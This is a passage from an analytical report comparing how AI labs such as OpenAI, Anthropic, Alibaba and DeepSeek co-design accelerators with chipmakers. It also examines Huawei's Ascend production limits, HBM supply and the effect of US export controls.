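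Knowledge from Google's TPU can also spread through suppliers. Broadcom helps Google turn its designs into finished chips and developed much of its advanced packaging method while doing so, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Broadcom can now offer the same method to OpenAI.

### Anthropic and Amazon's Trainium

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in November 2024 that it was working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip subsidiary, on future generations of Amazon's Trainium accelerator. Anthropic's engineers also write kernels directly for the chip and contribute to Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA. *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia* (Erlichman, 2026) describes the site in Austin, Texas, where Annapurna works on its processors.

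Trainium's clearest design choice is to treat tiles of a matrix as the basic unit of work. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, contrast this with Nvidia's chips, which began as graphics processors that run many small threads. Nvidia has since added matrix units, then a unit that moves tiles between memory and the cores, then separate memory for running totals. Trainium3 now roughly matches Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens and sometimes beats it.

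But every large AI lab multiplies matrices in tiles, so this choice isn't evidence that Anthropic asked for it. It is unclear which of Trainium's circuits, if any, Anthropic has changed.

Anthropic's use of the chips is better documented. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and to generate answers for reinforcement learning. Trainium has suited training research less well, because researchers try many new architectures and need software that supports a wide range of operations, while the models that serve customers change much more slowly. Amazon is now rebuilding Trainium's software so that ordinary programs in PyTorch, the most popular framework for AI research, run on it normally. The company uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated quality tests.

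Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. But Amazon's Trainium chips aren't exclusive to Anthropic, since OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

Like Huawei, Amazon has decided to sell more than one version of a chip generation instead of a single chip for every customer. In December 2026 it announced another version, the Trainium3SR (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as Amazon's entry into chips for very fast responses.

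### OpenAI and Broadcom

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design accelerators and whole systems, and would develop and deploy them with Broadcom (OpenAI, 2025). The first result is Jalapeño, an inference chip. Celestica helps with the boards and racks.

For Jalapeño, OpenAI made the unusual choice to use one kind of chip for all of inference. Huawei offers different chips for prefill and decode, and many operators of Nvidia and AMD chips assign the two stages to separate groups. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) explains that OpenAI expects the balance between the stages to keep changing, so separate groups would leave one short of work.

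A simple example shows the cost. An operator has 100 chips that are equally good at both stages. It assigns 60 to prefill and 40 to decode, because the work currently divides in that way. If decode grows to 70% of the work, the 40 decode chips limit the whole service to

40 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 57% of what a shared pool could do,

and about 43 of the prefill chips stand idle. To make up for this, the decode chips would have to be 1.75 times as fast.

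DeepSeek's own traffic could change by much more. Its cache supplied 97.2% of input tokens during the two hours for which it published figures. If that share fell to 50%, the number of new tokens to process would rise about 18-fold. Huawei's customers have some protection because the 950DT can handle prefill as well as decode.

A shared pool also avoids moving the KV cache between groups of chips. Jalapeño keeps the cache close to the cores that use it and turns off circuits that the current stage doesn't need. OpenAI argues that an idle chip in a divided fleet still draws power for its memory and network, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

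The separation still makes sense for a very large service with steady demand, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek may be in that position.

OpenAI's network is also very different from Huawei's. Each Jalapeño chip can send 600 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its group of 128, and another 200 within a wider group of 2,048. OpenAI intends the faster links mainly for splitting matrices across chips and the slower ones for traffic between experts. At 4 bits, the chip performs 13.4 quadrillion operations a second, so even on the faster links the ratio in DeepSeek's balance rule is

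13,400 trillion ÷ 600 billion ≈ 22,300 operations per byte.

For V4-Pro with tokens sent in 4 bits, the limit is about 7,370 operations per byte. If Jalapeño ran that model at full arithmetic speed, expert traffic would take three times as long as the calculations. The 950DT, at about 2,000 operations per byte, has nearly four times the bandwidth it needs. Real chips rarely reach full speed, especially during decode, so Jalapeño's shortage is less serious than these figures suggest. But OpenAI, which also builds MoE models, clearly didn't design its chip around DeepSeek's rule.

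OpenAI's engineers could also change the design late. They said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that they had started without a complete specification and had made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze. A customer that writes requirements for another company's chip will seldom have that freedom, because its late requests compete with those of other customers.

The two companies plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of these systems by the end of 2029. Two racks with 128 Jalapeño chips and their host computers draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would power 8 million chips, fifty times the number of 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly plans for Inner Mongolia. Later generations will draw different amounts, so this is only a rough estimate.

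OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, said the company had no plans to sell Jalapeño to others because it needed so many chips itself (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips. These reports can both be true if Microsoft uses the chips to run OpenAI's models in its data centres, though how the capacity is divided isn't public.

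Broadcom may not remain OpenAI's only partner for custom chips. In *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, Ehsan (2026) writes that OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September 2026 and asks whether Samsung has taken any work from Broadcom.

### OpenAI and AMD

AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to many customers. In June 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, called OpenAI a "very early design partner" for the MI450 series, according to CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450*. Su said OpenAI had given AMD significant feedback on what the next generation of training and inference would require.

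The request Su described was surprisingly general. OpenAI's engineers had asked AMD for "lots and lots of flexibility because things change so much". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that Su's first ideas for the specifications had sounded too ambitious to be possible. So AMD seems to have proposed at least some of the main specifications, and OpenAI responded to them.

AMD (2026) gave a fuller account the following summer. OpenAI tells AMD how its models are changing and where bottlenecks are appearing, and AMD uses this feedback in its chips, systems and software. It helped shape the MI400 generation, which includes the MI450 series, and the exchange continues for the MI500. Engineers from both companies work side by side, and OpenAI had access to AMD's new Helios racks for several months before deployment. AMD doesn't name a circuit, memory size or link speed that it changed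 for OpenAI.

OpenAI has a financial interest in praising AMD. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several generations, under which it can receive up to 160 million AMD shares. It earns the shares in stages as it buys more chips, if AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. Still, the agreement is strong evidence that OpenAI's needs matter to AMD, because AMD wouldn't offer so much of the company to an ordinary customer.

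OpenAI influenced the chips but doesn't have exclusive use of them. AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026. According to 杨's (2026) report on Su's call with investors, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, the first Helios racks were running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as well as OpenAI by early November. Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of the MI450 series, according to AMD, and will use Claude to help improve AMD's software.

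If Huawei gives DeepSeek most of the early 960DTs, DeepSeek will have a privilege that OpenAI doesn't appear to have with AMD. But OpenAI's purchases are contractual and its reward in shares is public, while only anonymous sources have described any benefits for DeepSeek.

Like DeepSeek, OpenAI uses the same programming language on different chips. It develops Triton, a language for writing kernels quickly, and Gluon, which gives engineers more control over the hardware. It uses both on AMD's chips and also programs Jalapeño in Gluon. DeepSeek uses TileLang on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

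### Alibaba's models and chips

Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and its subsidiary T-Head designs processors. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Reuters report that Alibaba and Baidu, another Chinese technology company, are working on AI chips. The model developers and chip designers answer to the same management, as at Google.

T-Head's first AI chip for data centres, the Hanguang 800 of 2019, closely fitted the needs of its owner, Alibaba, which wanted to recognise the products in huge numbers of photographs on its shopping sites. The usual models for this were convolutional networks, which search an image for small patterns and have few parameters by today's standards. T-Head put 192 megabytes of memory on the chip and left out external memory, so it lost no time fetching data from outside.

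The choice worked well for images but badly for the language models that followed. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would need

671 gigabytes ÷ 192 megabytes ≈ 3,500 chips

just to store its parameters. T-Head's later Zhenwu 810E, which it presented in January 2026, has 96 gigabytes of memory, 500 times as much.

Alibaba offers its chips to other companies, mainly through its cloud. It also buys Huawei's chips, so having its own chip designers hasn't made it self-sufficient.

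### The arrangements side by side

| Lab and chipmaker | Who owns the chip design | Where the engineers work | Documented change for the lab | What the lab will buy | Can rivals get the chip? | Shared software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and Google | Google | In one company | Bfloat16, and a circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified | Internal supply | Yes, through Google's cloud | JAX and XLA |
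| Anthropic and Amazon | Amazon | Annapurna's sites, with the location of joint work unclear | No specific change established | More than $100 billion of Amazon's technology over ten years | Yes, through Amazon's cloud | Neuron |
| OpenAI and Broadcom | OpenAI, at least for the architecture | OpenAI tests the chip in its own labs | The whole architecture | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | No current plans | Gluon |
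| OpenAI and AMD | AMD | Side by side, at undisclosed sites | General flexibility | 6 gigawatts over several generations | Yes | Triton, Gluon and AMD's ROCm |
| Alibaba's model and chip teams | Alibaba | In one company | The Hanguang's design for image models | Internal supply | Yes, mainly through Alibaba's cloud | T-Head's own software |
| DeepSeek and Huawei | Huawei | Reportedly at DeepSeek's offices | No specific change established | No public contract, but reported plans for at least 160,000 950DTs | Yes | TileLang and CANN |

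The purchases in the third-to-last column are hard to compare because the companies use different units. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use the 160,000 chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them.

DeepSeek doesn't work exclusively with Huawei either. Before V4's release, DeepSeek spent several months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and a second Chinese chip designer, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026).

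### Does the relationship go beyond ordinary conversations?

The Information described DeepSeek's relationship with Huawei as closer than the usual conversations between companies. A typical chip buyer sees a confidential list of future products, tests early samples and reports faults. The largest AI labs get much more than that, so DeepSeek's relationship may be less unusual when compared with theirs.

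Nvidia is the best comparison, because DeepSeek has been its customer too. A US lawmaker said in January 2026 that Nvidia's engineers had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with training its models. If so, DeepSeek had already received close support from a chipmaker, and Huawei's help with kernels and training would continue normal practice with a new supplier.

Nvidia also discusses future chips with its customers. In November 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to adapt Anthropic's models to Nvidia's hardware and optimise future Nvidia architectures for Anthropic's work. This is the same kind of influence that The Information's sources attributed to DeepSeek, though the announcement doesn't prove that Nvidia changed any circuits for Anthropic.

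Customers sometimes also help write industry standards. Microsoft and Meta, two of Nvidia's biggest buyers, joined Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers in publishing the microscaling standard in 2023.

The Information's description is plausible, and probably accurate if the comparison is with an average buyer. But that doesn't mean DeepSeek is closer to Huawei than OpenAI is to AMD or Anthropic is to Nvidia. The Huawei engineers' long stay at DeepSeek is the most unusual part of the arrangement, but AMD and OpenAI engineers also work side by side.

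Access to an unfinished chip would be a better sign of an exceptional relationship. OpenAI has a simulator of Jalapeño that predicts performance to within 5% of the real hardware, so its engineers can test an idea before anyone manufactures it. If Huawei has given DeepSeek a similar simulator of the 970, DeepSeek could run designs for its next model on it and show Huawei where the chip would slow them down. That would be far more useful than a general request for faster links. Access to the 970's RTL code would indicate an even closer relationship, since it would amount to shared design work.

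### The case for fitting a chip to one lab's models

A general-purpose chip contains circuits that any one customer rarely uses. Designers of a custom chip can give the area and power those circuits would take to the work the customer does most. All About Circuits makes this argument for inference chips, which can devote all their area and power to the calculations and data movement that language models need.

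The gain from removing unused circuits is limited, though. If they take up 10% of the chip, replacing them with useful ones raises performance by at most about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

Removing a bottleneck can bring larger gains, depending on how much time the bottleneck takes. When the Shenzhen team post-trained V4 on the 910C, the backward pass of sparse attention took 17% of computing time, and computing took 47.8% of the total time. Even if a new circuit made this operation instantaneous, it would cut the total time by at most about 8%.

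Gains of this size are still worth having, since 10% more performance from a cluster of 160,000 chips is equivalent to adding 16,000 chips. But they are small compared with the gap between a 950DT and an Nvidia B200, which does about three times as much work. Huawei can't close that gap by removing a few circuits that DeepSeek doesn't use.

Early information about a lab's plans can be more valuable to chip designers than tailoring the chip to that lab, because the information helps them even if the chip ends up suiting every lab equally well.

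Jalapeño's results show how much careful design can achieve, although they don't isolate the effect of fitting a chip to particular models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia systems at peak throughput. Running DeepSeek's R1 at low load, it produced about 700 tokens a second per user, against 169 on Nvidia's GB300. Shan and colleagues watched these tests in OpenAI's lab. However, OpenAI supplied the numbers, the prompts were fairly short, and the GB300 is older than the Rubin chips that Jalapeño will compete with.

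OpenAI also says the advantage grew when it ran its own most advanced models, and attributes this to their size. Another possible reason is that the chip suits OpenAI's models better than anyone else's, and outsiders can't test which explanation is right.

### The case against

Models change faster than chips. DeepSeek used three attention designs in the sixteen months from V3 to V4. V3 read the whole KV cache, V3.2-Exp read only selected tokens, and V4 also compressed the cache. A new chip typically takes longer than that just to reach tape-out, so a chip that Huawei had designed closely around V3's attention would have arrived after DeepSeek had stopped using that design.

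The Hanguang 800 shows what can happen when the change is larger. T-Head knew its customer well, because the customer was its parent company, Alibaba, but it still couldn't foresee that language models would soon need thousands of times as much memory.

Huawei has a further problem that OpenAI doesn't have with Jalapeño, which is that it must satisfy many buyers. Suppose a feature takes up 5% of the chip and makes DeepSeek's models run 15% faster, but does nothing for anyone else. For DeepSeek, performance changes by a factor of 0.95 × 1.15 ≈ 1.09, a gain of 9%. Everyone else loses 5%. If s is the share of chips that go to customers who benefit, the average customer gains only when

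0.95 × (1 + 0.15 × s) > 1,

which requires s to be above about 35%. DeepSeek may get most of the early 960DTs, but it is unlikely to buy that large a share of all Ascend chips. Large internet companies buy them too, and their recommendation systems have different needs from a chatbot.

A lab's researchers may also avoid promising ideas that run slowly on its partner's chip, so the chipmaker sees no demand for a different design. The two companies would then keep improving a combination that rivals have already overtaken.

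### Shared needs and programmable chips

The 35% threshold matters much less if other labs need the same feature, and many of them now build mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three models, all of them MoE: its own GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek's R1, and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

DeepSeek's balance rule can measure how similar their needs are. With V3's number formats for traffic between chips, the limit is twice the width of an expert's inner layer.

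| Model | Width of each expert | Limit, in operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2,880 | 5,760 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,072 | 6,144 |

A chip with just enough bandwidth for V4-Pro would need 50% more for R1 or Kimi K2.5. A designer can cover that difference with a modest reserve, so a request from DeepSeek about expert traffic would help several labs.

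Attention varies more between models. OpenAI had not written kernels for R1's type of attention until it prepared for the benchmark, according to Shan and colleagues. If DeepSeek asked Huawei for a circuit that served only V4's compressed attention, few other customers would benefit today, and DeepSeek might abandon the method in its next model.

The other main way to prepare for change is to make the chip programmable. OpenAI acknowledges that each new family of models needs new kernels on Jalapeño. With help from its coding agent, Codex, its engineers got three models outside the original plan running fast within two months. For some parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. If kernels take this little work to write with AI, a chipmaker can worry less about whether people find its hardware easy to program.

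Good kernels can't make up for every weakness in a chip's design, because some choices are fixed in the hardware. For example, if a large matrix unit handles blocks 256 numbers wide and a model's matrix is 320 wide, the chip has to process two blocks, or 512 columns, and wastes 37.5% of the work. With blocks 128 wide, it has to process three, or 384 columns, and wastes about 17%. Jalapeño supports smaller blocks than the TPU and Trainium do, and Shan and colleagues consider this one reason it runs unfamiliar models well. However, smaller blocks usually need more control circuits and more data movement for the same arithmetic.

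Flexibility can be cheap in other parts of a system. Shan and colleagues estimate that the fast network accounts for only about 10% of the cost of a Jalapeño system, and they consider its large reach useful insurance for bigger models and longer texts. If the share were similar for Huawei, halving the network would save about 5% of the system's cost. Following DeepSeek's advice to stop adding bandwidth at the balance point would therefore save Huawei little money, and a change in the models could make the missing bandwidth a serious drawback. The advice makes more sense as a way to free up chip area, because Huawei could use the space taken up by links for arithmetic.

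Shorter development times would also weaken the case against specialisation. Because OpenAI developed Jalapeño quickly, it had to predict less about its future models than a company on a three-year schedule, but it still chose a fairly general chip. Shan and colleagues reject the common description of Jalapeño as specialised for OpenAI's models, and point to its performance on models from other labs.

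OpenAI is Jalapeño's only planned user and could have specialised the chip without affecting other customers, but it chose not to because it expected its own needs to change too much. Huawei has many more customers, which gives it reason to be more cautious. It has good reason to accept requests that remove delays in most MoE models, such as faster signalling between chips, and to leave DeepSeek's more specialised ideas to software.

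## How far does this free DeepSeek from Nvidia and US export controls?

Working with Huawei makes DeepSeek less dependent on Nvidia, but US export controls still affect it because they also restrict the memory and manufacturing tools Huawei needs for its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia makes. DeepSeek's engineers can help each Ascend chip do more work, but they can't increase the supply of chips.

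### More work per chip, or more chips

A data centre's capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the useful work each one does. Co-design mainly increases the useful work per chip.

For example, suppose DeepSeek plans a service around 160,000 chips, but Huawei can deliver only half of them in the first year. Suppose also that joint work on the hardware and software makes each chip 20% more productive. DeepSeek then has the equivalent of

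80,000 × 1.2 = 96,000 chips,

or 60% of what it planned for. The delivery rate and the 20% gain are assumptions. To make up for the whole shortage, each chip would have to do twice as much work.

If each chip does g times as much work, the gain can offset a shortfall of at most 1 − 1/g. The table shows this limit for one assumed gain and two measured ones.

| Source of the gain | Work per chip | Largest shortfall it can offset |
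|---|---|---|
| Circuits that suit DeepSeek's models (assumed) | 1.1 times | 9% |
| The Shenzhen team's software tuning for V4 training | 2.9 times | 66% |
| Better inference software on Nvidia's GB300 | 4.8 times | 79% |

The last figure comes from SemiAnalysis tests that Epoch AI cites, in which one software package produced 9,228 tokens a second per chip and another produced 1,920 at the same speed per user.

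Software can therefore make up for a serious shortage only if the existing software is poor. DeepSeek has little left to gain in its sparse-attention kernel for prefill, which already runs close to the 950's peak. Nvidia's customers can also improve their software. Even if every Ascend chip made in 2026 did 4.8 times as much work and Nvidia's chips did no more than before, Huawei's output would be only about 18% of Nvidia's.

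### How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling |
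| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI compares the two companies' output by converting it into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, based on peak arithmetic speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million that Nvidia will make equal 23 million. The conversion ignores software and networking, so it is only a rough guide to how much work the chips will do.

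HBM is the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung supplied 7 million of these in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on Chinese manufacturers, which are only starting to make HBM in quantity.

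Even the modest estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei hadn't named the source of the HBM it ships. Either CXMT and XMC supply less than Epoch AI assumes, or Huawei has a supplier that outsiders don't know about. The smuggling figure is also highly uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue.

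Sources disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI thinks it is similar to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones, because of its low speed and its position in a purported photograph of the chip. Shan and Patel call it HBM. The monitoring software on the 950PR they tested also labels it HBM, but may use that label for any memory in the package. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei can make more 950PRs without using up scarce HBM.

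The compute dies seem to be less of a bottleneck than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. They expected some finished dies to sit unused because Huawei had no HBM to go with them.

Defects still make each working die expensive, especially if the die is large. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. If defects are equally common on a larger die, the share of dies that work is

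0.7<sup>area ÷ 137</sup>.

That gives yields of about 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies and 35% for the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. SMIC's real yields aren't public, and Huawei can sell some imperfect dies with a few cores switched off. But the higher yield of smaller dies is probably why Huawei made the 950's smaller.

DeepSeek's advice could increase production. If DeepSeek identified circuits that no customer needed and that took up a tenth of the 950's compute die, removing them would raise the share of working dies to 39% and fit 11% more dies on each wafer. Together, these changes would yield about 23% more working dies per wafer. However, this would do little for the 950DT until Huawei had more HBM.

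The main constraint will probably change by 2028, when Epoch AI expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. In 2026 Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei. By 2028 the ratio falls to 11, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9. Better chip design will then matter more to Huawei's total output than it does now. The 970, the chip DeepSeek has the best chance of influencing, is due in 2028.

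### Why the 950 comes in so many versions

Chipmakers normally sort finished processors by quality, a practice called binning, and sell the weaker ones as cheaper models. According to Shan and Patel, Nvidia sorts only the processors, while Huawei also sorts the memory and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. The weaker parts may have defects, run too slowly or use too much power.

Pairing parts of similar quality avoids waste. Suppose 60% of processors and 60% of memory sets meet the full specification. If Huawei combined them at random, 36% of its chips would have two good parts, 16% would have two weak ones, and the remaining 48% would have a good part held back by a weak one. If Huawei matched them instead, 60% of its chips would have two good parts and 40% would have two weak ones.

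Huawei has done something similar before, with four versions of the older 910B. Shan and Patel found many versions of the 950, but they think some may exist only in simulations or for testing.

The variety means extra software work for DeepSeek. If a kernel divides its work into 32 equal parts, a 950PR with 32 matrix cores can do them all at once, but one with 28 has to run a second round for the last four. The job then takes twice as long, although the chip has only an eighth fewer cores. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the work differently for each version.

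钛媒体 compared Nvidia's B200 with a version of the 950DT that peaks at 804 TFLOP/s, while the best version reaches 1,034. If DeepSeek uses the slower version in production, its close relationship with Huawei hasn't kept it from getting weaker chips.

### DeepSeek's order for Inner Mongolia

TechNode reported in September that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for its Inner Mongolia data centre, for inference only. Deliveries could take more than a year, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Both accounts summarise the same Bloomberg story, which cited people familiar with the matter, so they don't confirm each other. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has published a contract.

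The order would be very large for both companies. It is equal to half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that these chips have 96 gigabytes of memory. If they had 144 gigabytes, like the version CBINEWS describes, the Chinese HBM in the estimate would be enough for only

240,000 × 96 ÷ 144 = 160,000 chips,

the same number as DeepSeek's order. At Epoch AI's assumed price of about $20,000 per chip, the order would cost $3.2 billion, more than 40% of what DeepSeek raised in its first round of outside funding.

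The chips' rated computing power would equal that of about 81,000 H100s, roughly 40 times that of the cluster that trained V3. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia makes that much computing power in less than a day and a half.

The timetable depends on construction as well as on Huawei. 刘 (2026), in *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek*, describes a plan to add about one gigawatt of data centre capacity in the city of Ulanqab, with part of it going online between late 2027 and early 2028. This is probably the project TechNode describes, which is also in Inner Mongolia and will eventually use power on a gigawatt scale. DeepSeek plans to build some of the capacity and rent the rest. Even at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, the 160,000 chips would use only about a third of a gigawatt.

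Cheap power would make up for some of Ascend's disadvantages. Electricity in Ulanqab can cost as little as 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to 刘, while prices in eastern China are generally above 0.6. DeepSeek can therefore afford to run more chips for the same work, if Huawei can supply them.

By November, DeepSeek's plans for the 950 had apparently expanded to include training V5 in 2027, according to Li. DeepSeek might use part of the Inner Mongolia order for this or buy separate chips.

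Training may need fewer chips than inference does. The leaked minutes of Liang's investor meeting mention 16,000 Ascend 950s. If each ran at the 267 TFLOP/s that the Shenzhen team achieved on the older 910C, they could do the computation for training V4-Pro, which uses about 49 billion parameters per token, in about 26 days. Failures would make it take longer, and V5 may be a bigger model. Still, the number of chips is probably a smaller obstacle to training than their reliability. Inference needs more capacity for each additional user, for as long as the service runs.

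### Who waits if DeepSeek goes first

Huawei doesn't have enough chips for everyone. At its Connect conference in September, it admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). If DeepSeek gets most of the early 960DTs, as The Information reported, other buyers will have to wait longer for Huawei's best chip for training and decode.

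The wait could be long because the 960DT needs 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. The HBM that Epoch AI estimates China will produce in 2026 would be enough for only about 80,000 960DTs. Production should be higher in 2027, when Epoch AI expects CXMT to go from using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM to 55,000. But Huawei will also need HBM for the 950DTs it still owes DeepSeek and others.

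The Information said ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 950PRs, so DeepSeek's priority for the 960DT wouldn't directly delay those deliveries. That priority would matter more if these companies wanted to train their next models on Ascend or run decode on it at large scale. There is no public record of how many chips each company has received.

These companies have alternatives to Huawei. ByteDance has used chips from Cambricon, a Chinese competitor, and Alibaba designs its own. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two chipmakers were set to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers as Nvidia retreated. But other Chinese chip designers also need HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will take 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65% in 2028. Companies that buy from Huawei's Chinese rivals may therefore face the same memory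 shortage.

Huawei also wants to sell abroad. *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) describes plans to offer systems of up to 8,192 Ascend 950s in South Korea. One system of that size would use the equivalent of 5% of DeepSeek's order, so significant exports would add to the shortage in China.

Buyers that have to wait for the 960DT may get better software with it if DeepSeek has published its kernels by then, but this is probably little compensation for a company that needs capacity immediately.

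### What US rules restrict

The US requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the limits several times. It blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, under conditions that include a volume cap and testing in the US. That policy still barred sales of Blackwell chips.

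The H200 would be a real alternative to Ascend for DeepSeek. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, about twice that of the 950DT, so around 81,000 H200s would match DeepSeek's planned order on paper. But a US licence doesn't guarantee a sale, because Chinese authorities have encouraged DeepSeek to use domestic chips.

Other rules restrict how Huawei can make its chips. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. The controls also bar the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making Ascend dies, although Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them anyway. The HBM rules of December 2024 cut off legal imports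 of the memory Huawei needs most.

The US has also tried to discourage companies from using Ascend. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using the 910B, 910C or 910D could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably developed or made them with US technology and without the necessary licence. The warning predates the 950. It has little practical effect on DeepSeek, which runs Huawei's chips in China, already can't buy Nvidia's best ones legally, and has less to lose than a South Korean company that depends on American suppliers.

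### Do the controls help or hurt Huawei?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred on Chinese competitors. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but others have described the same effect. According to Shan and Patel, DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove its chips. Epoch AI describes how the effect could build on itself. Because hardware is scarce, Chinese labs have a reason to tune their software closely to Ascend, which exposes weaknesses that Huawei can fix in CANN and in later chips, and the better chips then attract more labs.

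Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which cites The Register. Xu based this on Huawei's own data, and reliable figures for Nvidia's share are hard to get. Even if Xu is right, Ascend's lead may be due more to Nvidia's absence than to the quality of Huawei's chips.

The controls are only one reason for the shift. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the US imposed broad limits on AI chip sales to China. Patel and colleagues argue that Beijing wants control over every layer of AI technology and would never willingly rely on foreign suppliers. If so, some version of the partnership would probably have developed without the controls, though DeepSeek would have had much less reason to hurry.

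Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues put more weight on how the controls limit production. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks, Chinese officials asked the US to relax its HBM rules but didn't ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, which suggests that China's worst shortage was memory. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make only about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM, compared with more than 5 million if it could get enough memory for every die.

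Huawei adapted better than Patel and colleagues expected. They thought it would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million. Half of these are 950PRs, which Huawei seems to have designed around memory it could get. Slower memory works reasonably well for prefill, though Patel and colleagues had dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading models.

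The export controls still have a large effect, because the 950PR can't replace HBM chips in decode and the 910C relies on a stockpile that can be used only once. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide would raise this to about 11% and cost more than $40 billion.

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the US should sell China enough Nvidia chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. DeepSeek's history gives his argument some support, since the lab went back to Nvidia when R2 failed to train on Ascend. Epoch AI says Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it. A lab with plenty of Nvidia chips has less reason to spend months rewriting kernels for Huawei or explaining its needs to Huawei's designers.

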